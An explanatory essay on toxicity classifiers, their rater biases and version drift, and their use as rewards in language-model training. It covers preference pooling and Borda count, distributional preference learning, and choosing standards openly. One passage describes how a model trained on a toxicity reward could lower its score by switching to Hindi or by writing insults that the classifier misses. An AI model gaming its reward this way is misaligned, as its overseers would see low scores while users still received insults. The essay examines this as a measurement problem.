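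Some evidence suggests that different classifiers rank texts similarly. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports that Perspective's scores for tweets had a correlation of 0.85 with Detoxify's and 0.72 with those from OpenAI's moderation service. The second figure is more informative, because Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw, which developed Perspective. But two classifiers can agree closely on most tweets and still share a bias against one dialect.

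Researchers can also check that a result doesn't depend on an arbitrary cut-off. *Characterizing Twitter Users Who Engage in Adversarial Interactions against Political Candidates* (2020) repeated its analysis at several cut-offs and added a large hand-coded sample to check whether the method detects some kinds of abuse better than others. The hand-coding matters more because errors that fall mostly on one side can produce the same false result at every cut-off.

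Some unequal errors have nothing to do with raters. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding by Talas and Hutchings that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. Perspective would therefore miss an insult at the end of a long forum post but score the same insult in a tweet, making the forum look more civil than Twitter.

### How a shift in topic breaks a comparison

Suppose a platform's readers would call 5% of its posts about football and 5% of its posts about religion toxic, in both 2023 and 2025. The classifier catches 60% of the toxic posts on each topic. It also flags 2% of the harmless posts about football and 12% of the harmless posts about religion, because the names of faiths raise its scores too much.

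| Topic | Toxic to readers | Flagged | Share of all posts, 2023 | Share of all posts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 5% | 4.9% | 90% | 60% |
| Religion | 5% | 14.4% | 10% | 40% |

The platform's flagged share rises by almost half, from 5.9% to 8.7%, although readers would notice no change. Even if toxic posts had fallen to 4% on both topics, the flagged share would have risen to 8.2%. The flagged share can rise in the same way if the platform attracts new users who write in a dialect that the classifier flags too often.

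Comparing posts within each topic exposes the problem, because 4.9% of football posts and 14.4% of religion posts are flagged in both years. But a topic shift can also reflect a real change. According to SPSP's *American Politicians Have Become Less Civil on Twitter Over Time*, a press release on the study by Frimer and colleagues, tweets about Donald Trump accounted for much of the measured rise in incivility in Congress. If readers find those tweets ruder than others, Congress did become less civil, and the topic explains why. If the classifier only wrongly flags them more often, part of the rise is spurious. Researchers can't tell which is true from the scores, but they can check by hand-labelling tweets on the same topics from early and late years.

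### The same text scored again

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues published RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, to test whether language models produce toxic text. They used Perspective to pick 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, then split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers test a model by giving it the prompts and scoring the toxicity of what it writes next.

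Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the same sentences with Perspective in February 2023. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. (They report a 49% reduction, which Hartmann and colleagues repeat, but the two counts give 46%.) About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. Anyone comparing a collection scored in 2020 with a similar one scored in 2023 would have concluded that toxicity had almost halved.

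Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for the start of a sentence explaining that arthropods are invertebrates dropped from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang dropped from 0.87 to 0.01. Raters are very unlikely to have found either toxic, so the older version probably estimated its raters' judgement badly.

The fall probably exaggerates how much Perspective's scores changed on ordinary text. Highly toxic sentences are rare on web pages, so a search for 25,000 of them will also collect many harmless ones that the classifier scored too high. A later version with different mistakes would give those sentences lower scores even if it were no more lenient overall. But scores also fell on text that nobody had selected this way. Yang and colleagues tested UDDIA, a method of making language models less toxic, using 25 continuations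 of each prompt. In their published results, the highest score for each prompt averaged 33.2%. When the same continuations were rescored a few months later, the average was 23.6%.

The change also affected rankings. HELM, a public benchmark run from Stanford University, had tested 37 language models by having each write five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts from the collection. Its main measure was the "toxic fraction", the share of continuations that Perspective classified as toxic. The models had joined the benchmark at different times, so the table mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything in April 2023, the toxic fraction changed for 13 models and the rank for 24. Two of OpenAI's models changed places:

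| Model | Published toxic fraction | Published rank | Rescored toxic fraction | Rescored rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-curie-001 | 10.7% | 35 | 9.0% | 23 |
| text-davinci-002 | 10.1% | 31 | 10.1% | 34 |

Lower ranks are less toxic. A change of only 1.7 percentage points produced the twelve-place jump. With 5,000 continuations per model, the difference between two models near 10% is uncertain by roughly 1.2 points from chance alone. The models in 23rd and 34th place were 1.1 points apart after rescoring, so the order in that part of the table meant little under any version of Perspective.

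Larger differences between models remained after rescoring. Several models from Cohere, where Pozzobon and colleagues worked, had toxic fractions of about 2% both before and after. Even a gap between 2% and 9% can't be interpreted without checking how the models generated their text, because HELM counted identical toxic continuations of a prompt only once yet still divided by all five continuations. A model whose settings made it write the same continuation every time could therefore never have a toxic fraction above 20%, however toxic its output.

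Rescoring a model's responses but not the prompts creates a further problem. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many kept the prompt labels from 2020. Suppose a model responds toxically to 60% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones. If half of the prompts labeled toxic are actually harmless, like the one about arthropods, the model's measured rate on "toxic" prompts is 35%. Correcting the labels would raise that rate to 60% without any change in the model. Pozzobon and colleagues found the same pattern, with models appearing more toxic once the prompts were also rescored.

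They recommend that researchers publish the text their models generate, record the date of scoring and rescore all the text in a comparison together. They also suggest that a benchmark keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever a model is added, to reveal any change in the classifier. After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rescore old text with it. Hartmann and colleagues scored their archive between May and August 2026 and timestamped every record. Researchers can at least run a new classifier on the same texts and compare its scores with Perspective's last ones.

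### Politicians' tweets

Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress with human coding of political incivility. As Hartmann and colleagues report, the best F1 at any cut-off was 0.33. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The result is always closer to the lower of the two, so a classifier can't make up for very poor precision by flagging everything. Quite different classifiers can have an F1 of 0.33. Here are three of them, tested on 1,000 tweets of which 100 are uncivil:

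| Tweets flagged | Uncivil tweets among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 21 | 81% | 21% | 0.33 |
| 100 | 33 | 33% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 200 | 50 | 25% | 50% | 0.33 |

A moderator might find the first classifier useful and the third useless. How bad 0.33 is also depends on how common incivility was. Flagging every tweet gives perfect recall and precision p, the share of uncivil tweets, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), which equals 0.33 when p is about a fifth. A search over all cut-offs includes one low enough to flag everything, so no more than about a fifth of the tweets in this study can have been uncivil. If the share was close to that limit, Perspective did hardly better than flagging everything. If it was 2%, flagging everything would have scored only 0.04, and Perspective's ranking was very informative.

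The human coders are also raters with their own instructions. *Incivility Does Not Exist* (2026) argues that incivility is only a subjective perception that depends on context. On that view, 0.33 shows that Perspective predicted these coders' judgments poorly, and other coders might have produced a different figure. Even so, anyone who calls a high score "political incivility" needs to show that some relevant group would agree, and these coders often didn't.

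A classifier that mislabels many individual tweets can still get a comparison right if its errors affect both sides equally. But it may miss differences that people see. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021), people judged a month of three American news programmes and found significant differences in civility that Perspective could not reliably detect. Its scores were especially noisy for speech between civil and borderline, and it tended to treat mentions of identity as incivility. Two sources with similar average scores may therefore differ greatly in how civil their audience finds them.

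Törnberg and Chueri (2025), in *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, applied two instruments to nearly the same tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries. The share of tweets that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, classified as severely uncivil rose from about 2.7% in 2017 to 5.8% in 2021–22. Perspective's scores showed no trend. By both measures, more populist parties were less civil, and governing parties were more civil than the opposition.

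Törnberg and Chueri attribute the missing trend in Perspective's scores to its retraining and its poor coverage of some languages. Retraining can distort a trend only if researchers score the tweets at different times, because a single scoring run would apply much the same version to every year. Perspective and GPT-4.1 also measured different things. "The minister is incompetent" counts as severe incivility under the GPT-4.1 instructions, but many of Perspective's raters might have considered it ordinary criticism. When Törnberg and Chueri included mild incivility, the GPT-4.1 trend was weaker too. Parliaments may have seen more accusations of incompetence and corruption without much more rudeness, in which case both sets of scores could be accurate.

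Törnberg and Chueri say that their comparison requires errors to be about equally common across parties, countries and years, and that equal errors would make their estimates too small. They publish the full instructions and name the exact version of GPT-4.1, which they ran on all the tweets on 23 May 2026. Against four trained coders, the model's precision was 0.84 and its recall 0.65. In their methods, they describe checks for unequal errors across languages, countries and parties, but their main result compares years. Separate precision and recall figures for 2017 and 2022 would test that result more directly.

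Levels are even harder to compare across studies. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) used Detoxify with a cut-off of 0.82 and counted 0.8% of American legislators' tweets as uncivil. Törnberg and Chueri counted 5.1% of tweets as severely uncivil and 22.4% as uncivil to some degree. The classifier, the definition and the cut-off all differ, so these figures don't show that American legislators are politer than members of parliament elsewhere.

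### One classifier for labels, filters and grades

A comparison is also unreliable when the classifier helped produce one of the things being compared. Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers use Perspective's scores as training labels, developers use them to remove "toxic" text from training data, and evaluators then use Perspective to grade the resulting models. When Perspective flags text by mistake, developers remove it from the training data, and evaluators can't detect the loss from the final grade because it contains the same mistake.

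Suppose a language model writes 1,000 replies and Perspective flags 100 of them. Readers would object to 40 of the flagged replies and to 30 of the other 900. One team of developers filters the training text with Perspective so thoroughly that its new model writes only the kinds of reply that Perspective does not flag. Another team has readers do the filtering, and its model writes only the kinds of reply that readers accept.

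| Model | Flagged by Perspective | Readers object |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 7% |
| Filtered with Perspective | 0% | 3.3% |
| Filtered by readers | 6.5% | 0% |

The first team's model scores far better on Perspective than the second team's, but readers would rank it lower. It has also stopped writing 60 in every 1,000 replies that nobody minded. Hartmann and colleagues point out that such losses fall mostly on African American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs, because Perspective flags these too often. A real filter would be less thorough than this one, so the distortion would be smaller.

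The circular test shows that the filter lowered the score it was designed to lower, but it can't show that readers would find the model's output less toxic or that a model made another way is worse.

Replacing Perspective with another classifier doesn't necessarily remove the circularity. Detoxify, for example, may misjudge some of the same comments as Perspective. Hanley and Durumeric (2025) built a toxicity detector that outperformed Perspective on test comments from Civil Comments, then used it to study 89.6 million tweets. The test shows that their detector better predicts how Civil Comments raters judge comments, but it doesn't show whether the detector also better predicts how Twitter users would judge tweets.

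### Two claims rewritten

A claim about a measurement should let readers work out whose judgement it estimates. Take "Platform X became more toxic between 2023 and 2025" and suppose that it rests on the figures in the topic example. With the details filled in, it might read:

Perspective gave a toxicity score above 0.7 to 5.9% of X's English posts from 2023 and 8.7% of those from 2025. Both years' posts were scored in the first week of March 2026. The share scoring above 0.7 did not rise among posts about football or religion. Jigsaw trained Perspective mainly on answers from crowd workers of undisclosed background, who could mark a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, or if it seemed somewhat likely to make a user leave.

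The scoring date has to be used in place of a version number, because Jigsaw didn't provide one. The rewritten claim still establishes that X now has more posts of the kind that Perspective flags, and that the change came from what people discuss. To establish that X's users, or even Perspective's own raters, would call more of its posts toxic, the researchers would also need people to label a sample from each year.

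The second claim is "text-curie-001 is less toxic than text-davinci-002", which follows from the rescored HELM table:

In April 2023, Perspective classified 9.0% of text-curie-001's continuations of HELM's prompts as toxic, compared with 10.1% of text-davinci-002's. These figures use a score cut-off of 0.5 and count repeated continuations once. The score estimates the judgement of crowd workers of undisclosed background, who followed Jigsaw's instructions and saw each comment on its own.

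This result shows a difference between two sets of text under one version of one classifier. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and HELM's earlier published scores ranked the models in the opposite order. The prompts were fragments of web pages that Gehman and colleagues had chosen by toxicity score, so the result is a poor guide to what either model would write for someone asking for help with a letter. A company choosing between the two models would learn more by giving both the same few hundred requests from its own customers and asking some of those customers to judge the replies.

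## What a model learns when the score is its reward

Developers use toxicity scores both to measure and to change what a language model writes. The simplest way to change it is to filter the model's training text. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Google and DeepMind report scoring training text with Perspective and removing what it flags. A model trained on little such text is less likely to write it.

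A developer can also filter the output. The system writes several replies to each prompt, a classifier scores them, and the user sees the one with the lowest score. Other methods steer the model as it writes, adjusting its activations to lower the text's predicted toxicity.

Reinforcement learning builds the score into the training goal. The model writes replies, a program gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely. If the reward is minus the toxicity score, training pushes the score down. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because otherwise the model could get a nearly perfect reward by giving the same bland reply to everything. With the most common penalty, the ideal result has a simple form:

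new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × e^(−s/β)

Here s is the reply's toxicity score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β = 0.1 and 80% of raters come from group A and 20% from group B, the divided comment, "Of course you people are upset again," scores 0.38, and training makes it about 45 times rarer relative to a reply that scores zero. With equal numbers from each group, it scores 0.575 and becomes about 314 times rarer, a sevenfold difference due only to which raters the company recruited.

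The score estimates the share of raters who would call a text toxic, so a model trained to lower it learns to avoid text that the classifier predicts the original raters would have objected to.

### The wrong raters or the wrong prediction

Using the score as a reward can go wrong because the original raters judge differently from the model's users, or because the classifier mispredicts the original raters. For example, a model could cut the Perspective score of the insult that Ghosh and colleagues tested from 0.97 to 0.10 by switching from English to Hindi, though a Hindi speaker would be no less insulted. If the original raters didn't know the Hindi word, the model would be following their judgement instead of its users', and if they did know it, the model would be exploiting a classifier error.

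Classifier errors matter more in training than in an ordinary accuracy test. Suppose a classifier gives 99% of a model's insults a score of 0.9 and the other 1% a score of 0.05. With β = 0.1, training makes the recognised insults about 8,000 times rarer relative to harmless replies with a score of zero, but the missed ones only 1.6 times rarer. The trained model insults people far less often, but the classifier misses about 98% of the insults it still writes, so the score is almost useless for finding them.

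Errors in the other direction suppress harmless text. With the same β, training on Perspective's scores would reduce the probability of the prayer for suffering Muslims (0.67) by a factor of 22 relative to the version about suffering "people" (0.36).

### Human ratings after detoxification

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind compared scores with human judgement after several such interventions. Their model had 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their strictest filter removed every training document that Perspective scored above 0.05, which left 22% of them. They also filtered the model's output, using a separate classifier trained on Civil Comments to choose from up to four continuations of each prompt.

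These methods lowered the score substantially. Given a non-toxic prompt from RealToxicityPrompts, the original model had a 44% chance of producing at least one continuation out of 25 that scored above 0.5. The strictest filtering of the training text reduced that chance to 17%, and filtering the output as well reduced it to 1%.

They then asked 49 annotators to judge 300 continuations from each version of the model, using a slightly adapted form of Perspective's rater instructions. The human ratings fell too, and the versions ranked in roughly the same order as they had by score. So the interventions reduced what people objected to, at least for people following those instructions.

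Among the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75, the share that annotators rated toxic fell as the interventions got stronger. After the strongest interventions, annotators rated most of them non-toxic. Many of these false positives mentioned an identity. Of the continuations scoring above 0.5 from the model trained on the most strictly filtered text, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

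The share of false alarms can grow simply because toxic text becomes rarer, even if the model hasn't learned to fool the classifier. Suppose a classifier flags 60% of toxic continuations and 2% of harmless ones. If 20% of a model's continuations are toxic, about 88% of the flagged ones are toxic. If an intervention reduces the toxic continuations to 1%, only 23% of the flagged ones are toxic, although the classifier's error rates haven't changed. A developer who then lowers the score further mostly removes harmless text. Welbl and colleagues likewise doubted that further reductions in the score would make their models less toxic as judged by people.

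The filtering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. After the strictest filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women.

When a model's output is filtered, its average prediction error can fail to show this kind of damage. If the filter accepts at least a fraction ε of what the model writes, the average error per token (a word or part of a word) can rise by at most −ln(ε)/n on a text of n tokens. For a 100-token text and a filter that accepts only 1%, the maximum rise is 0.046, while the unfiltered model's average error is about 2.4. A filter could therefore reject nearly everything about female actors and barely change the average error.

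Scores can mislead a developer about who gets toxic replies, as the results on dialect show. When the researchers used tweets as prompts, the strictly filtered model still seemed worse for speakers of African American English, because at least one continuation scored above 0.5 for 22% of prompts in that dialect, compared with 14% in White-aligned English. But human raters gave the continuations average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, which is not a meaningful difference in samples of 100. The instructions didn't draw the raters' attention to dialect, and some raters may have missed things that speakers of African American English would notice.

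### What detoxification cost some speakers

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) examined that drawback more closely in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and trained all four on Civil Comments. Before training, they discarded the comments that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic, because the raters disagreed about them. The divided comment, with a share of 0.38, would have been among them. Removing such comments makes the labels look cleaner, but it leaves the model with no examples of comments that only a minority of raters call toxic.

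The researchers measured perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely words each time. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minority identities. The original model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. Another method, at a strong setting, raised that ratio to almost 400.

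Crowd workers also compared the detoxified models' continuations with the original model's and found the quality lower for prompts in African American English. Every detoxified model tended to change the subject. Workers judged the method with the 400-fold gap to be better at staying on topic only half as often when the prompt was in that dialect.

Xu and colleagues blame both crowd workers who misjudge an unfamiliar dialect and the frequency of identity words in toxic comments, which leads to classifier errors. The first is a problem with whose judgement the labels record. The experiment used the same set of labels throughout, so it can't show how much each cause contributed.

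### Newer methods and current reward models

Newer training methods lower the score further, though researchers still often test them on old models. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists results for a larger version of GPT-2 on RealToxicityPrompts. Three reinforcement-learning methods cut the probability of a toxic continuation from 25.4% to between 2.6% and 4.4%. A measure of the text's variety fell from 0.87 to between 0.76 and 0.80, and the method with the lowest toxicity also produced the least varied text. These automatic measurements don't show whether readers would notice the same improvement.

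*DSCD* (2025) presents a way to steer newer chat models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2, as they write. Its success rates were lower when GPT-4o judged the replies than when a smaller classifier did. *DSCD* attributes this to the smaller classifier, which it says recognises certain words without understanding the reply. Some of the drop could instead come from different standards, because GPT-4o may count things as harmful that the people whose ratings trained the smaller classifier would have accepted.

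Developers can also do without a separate classifier. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) proposes having a language model detect and correct its own toxic text. This avoids the errors of an external classifier, but the standard then depends on whatever judgements the model absorbed from its training data, and it's even harder to say whose judgements they are.

Modern chatbots mostly learn from a broader reward than a toxicity score. Raters choose the better of two replies, and a reward model learns to score that reply higher. Their choices combine judgements about toxicity with judgements about accuracy, tone and everything else. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on average for text in African American English than for text in White-aligned English. The models also often gave text in African American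 English lower rewards, and they favoured replies in White-aligned English even when the user had written in African American English.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found a less consistent pattern in ten openly available reward models. Each model scored the same correct answers to reasoning problems written in standard American English and in African American English. Eight of the ten showed a significant difference in average reward, but its direction depended on the task. Pooled across models, rewards were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for African American English on logic and planning problems. All the differences were small. When the models scored words in isolation, words found only in the dialect texts got higher rewards than words found only in the standard ones.

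Yang's results are evidence against a uniform penalty on the dialect, but they don't contradict the earlier finding. Yang changed the dialect of the question and kept the answer the same. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the reward falls when the chatbot's own reply is in the dialect, which would train the chatbot to avoid it.

### How comparisons pool the raters

Comparisons also combine disagreeing raters in a different way from toxicity labels. The standard method assumes that every reply has a single value u, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B is

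P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Training adjusts the values to best fit the raters' choices. The formula doesn't include the rater's identity, so it models disagreement between groups as if it were random indecision.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a model trained on unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of outputs, and able to give each output any value, ranks the outputs by Borda count. This is a voting rule that here means the average probability that raters prefer an output to the alternatives. If the developer instead asks raters to put a number on each output and fits the model to those numbers by squared error, the model learns the average number for each output.

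The reason for the Borda ranking is fairly simple. At the best fit, the formula's predicted average win rate for each output equals its actual average win rate. Outputs with higher values always have higher predicted win rates, so ranking by value and ranking by win rate give the same order. (Developers often add a small term that keeps the values from growing too large, and the ranking still holds with it.)

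Suppose 60% of raters value output A at 1 and 40% value it at −9, while everybody values output B at 0. A wins 60% of comparisons with B, so its learned value is higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But the average value of A is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−9) = −3, so regression on the ratings gives B the higher score.

Comparisons can't show how much the 40% dislike A. If they valued it at −1 instead of −9, A's average would be 0.2 and it would be the better choice on average, but it would still win 60% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are.

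The ranking also depends on which other outputs the raters compare. Add an output C that everyone values at −1:

| Output | Value to 60% of raters | Value to 40% of raters | Average value | Win rate, A and B only | Average win rate with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −9 | −3 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 70% |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 | not compared | 20% |

B now ranks first because it beats C every time, even though 60% of raters still prefer A to B and nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. A still ranks above C by average win rate, but last by average value.

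Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In this example, the 60% who like A could pretend to prefer C to B. B's average win rate would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, which would put A back in first place.

The two ways of pooling give the same ranking when rater disagreement adds the same kind of random spread to every output, because comparisons then rank the outputs by average value. Such uniform disagreement is unlikely for toxicity, since nearly all raters agree about a plain insult but groups of raters split over an insinuation.

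Average values make sense only if one rater's −9 means the same as another's, and they let a few people with extreme opinions outweigh everyone else. Ordinary toxicity labels don't measure intensity. If the 40% call A toxic and nobody calls B toxic, B ranks better, with a classifier score of 0 against A's 0.40, but A's score would be the same if the 40% found it only mildly rude.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons of its responses would teach the chatbot to leave the grant out, which would help most users slightly and greatly harm the students who need it.

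### Learning a range of values

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each output a range of possible values. In one version, the range is a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that raters prefer A to B is

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. The three-output example shows how comparisons can reveal a wide range. Everybody prefers B to C, so an output that everyone valued alike should do better against C than against B. A wins 60% of the time against both, which suggests that people disagree about A itself. The method still can't recover the −9, because the comparisons don't contain it.

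The researchers summarise the disagreement in a dataset with a figure called r²:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within outputs)

r² is 1 when the outputs explain all the variation in value, and it falls when something unrecorded, such as the rater's identity, also affects value. In a test on a public dataset where some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, the bell-curve version gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons, but only 0.53 for the two together. The method thus detected the difference in instructions without data on which instructions each rater had followed.

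A developer can also make the reward more cautious by ranking replies by the low end of their range instead of the middle. In the same study, the better of two versions of this method made the reward model prefer unsafe replies about half as often, and reduced its accuracy in judging helpfulness by only two percentage points.

For toxicity, though, ranking by the low end gives most weight to whoever objects most. That protects group B from the divided comment, but it would also penalise the comment about fear for gay family members, which control raters called toxic and LGBTQ raters did not. The range shows that people disagree about a reply, but the developer still has to decide whose objection should count.

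### Training on different groups' ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests how much a trained model changes with the choice of raters and the rule for pooling their ratings. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to gender-related prompts, then trained seven language models on different parts of the data. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the models' outputs.

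Men rated the same replies as less toxic than women did, so models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. This difference is small compared with the 0.242 drop from training on everyone's ratings. Women disagreed with each other about as much as men did, so neither set of ratings represents a single shared view.

The way the researchers pooled the ratings mattered more:

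| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters carries useful information. Comparing keeping every rating with pooling is partly unfair, because keeping every rating gives the model about three times as many training examples, and raters agreed completely on only about 15% of replies. But averaging, like majority voting, leaves one label per reply, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Its advantage over majority voting is therefore better evidence that voting discards information the model could have used.

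GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it applied one standard to every model. A lower score shows that a model moved further toward replies that GPT-4o-mini scores as less toxic. It doesn't show that the men or the women whose ratings trained the model would prefer its replies. The researchers could have tested that by asking them.

### Choosing a standard openly

Every reward favours somebody's standard, because it has to rank one reply above another and people disagree about the ranking. More data or better statistics will not change this. A developer who hires whoever is available and pools their answers by default has also picked a standard, without knowing what it is.

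The developer can instead write the standard down. It needs to specify whose judgement counts, what question they answer and how to combine their answers. For output A, the rule "choose what most users prefer" and the rule "avoid anything that a third of users strongly object to" give opposite results. If the developer publishes the first rule, someone in the 40% can argue against it, which is hard to do with only a score from an undocumented reward model.

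Several existing tools make it easier to apply a written standard. Jury learning lets a developer specify the mix of raters. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) presents a toxicity model that accounts for both the rater's group and the group a comment is about, instead of learning one majority label. A developer could combine such predictions into a reward with published weights for each group, but the model's errors about small groups would then also affect training. A guard model can supply a reward based on a written policy, but developers also need to check that it applies the policy as intended.

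The developer can then test the trained model against the standard. Suppose a company decides that, on average, no more than 5% of its Nigerian users should find a chatbot reply insulting. Its classifier predicts 3%. The company shows each of 500 replies to ten users sampled from that group, and they call the replies insulting 12% of the time, so the model fails. If people from the original rater population call the same replies insulting only 3% of the time, the classifier predicted their ratings well and the company trained on the wrong people's judgement. If their rate is also 12%, training has probably favoured replies for which the classifier's predictions are too low.

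The company also has to find out why its users disagree. Oesterling and colleagues recommend a different response to each cause: better training for raters who misread the task, clearer wording where the policy is vague, and deliberation where people hold different values. They admit that vagueness and differences in values are hard to separate, because clarifying a rule often means taking a side. If some users find any joke about religion insulting and others don't, the company can write a clause about religious jokes, but it will have to tell one group that the chatbot won't follow their judgement.
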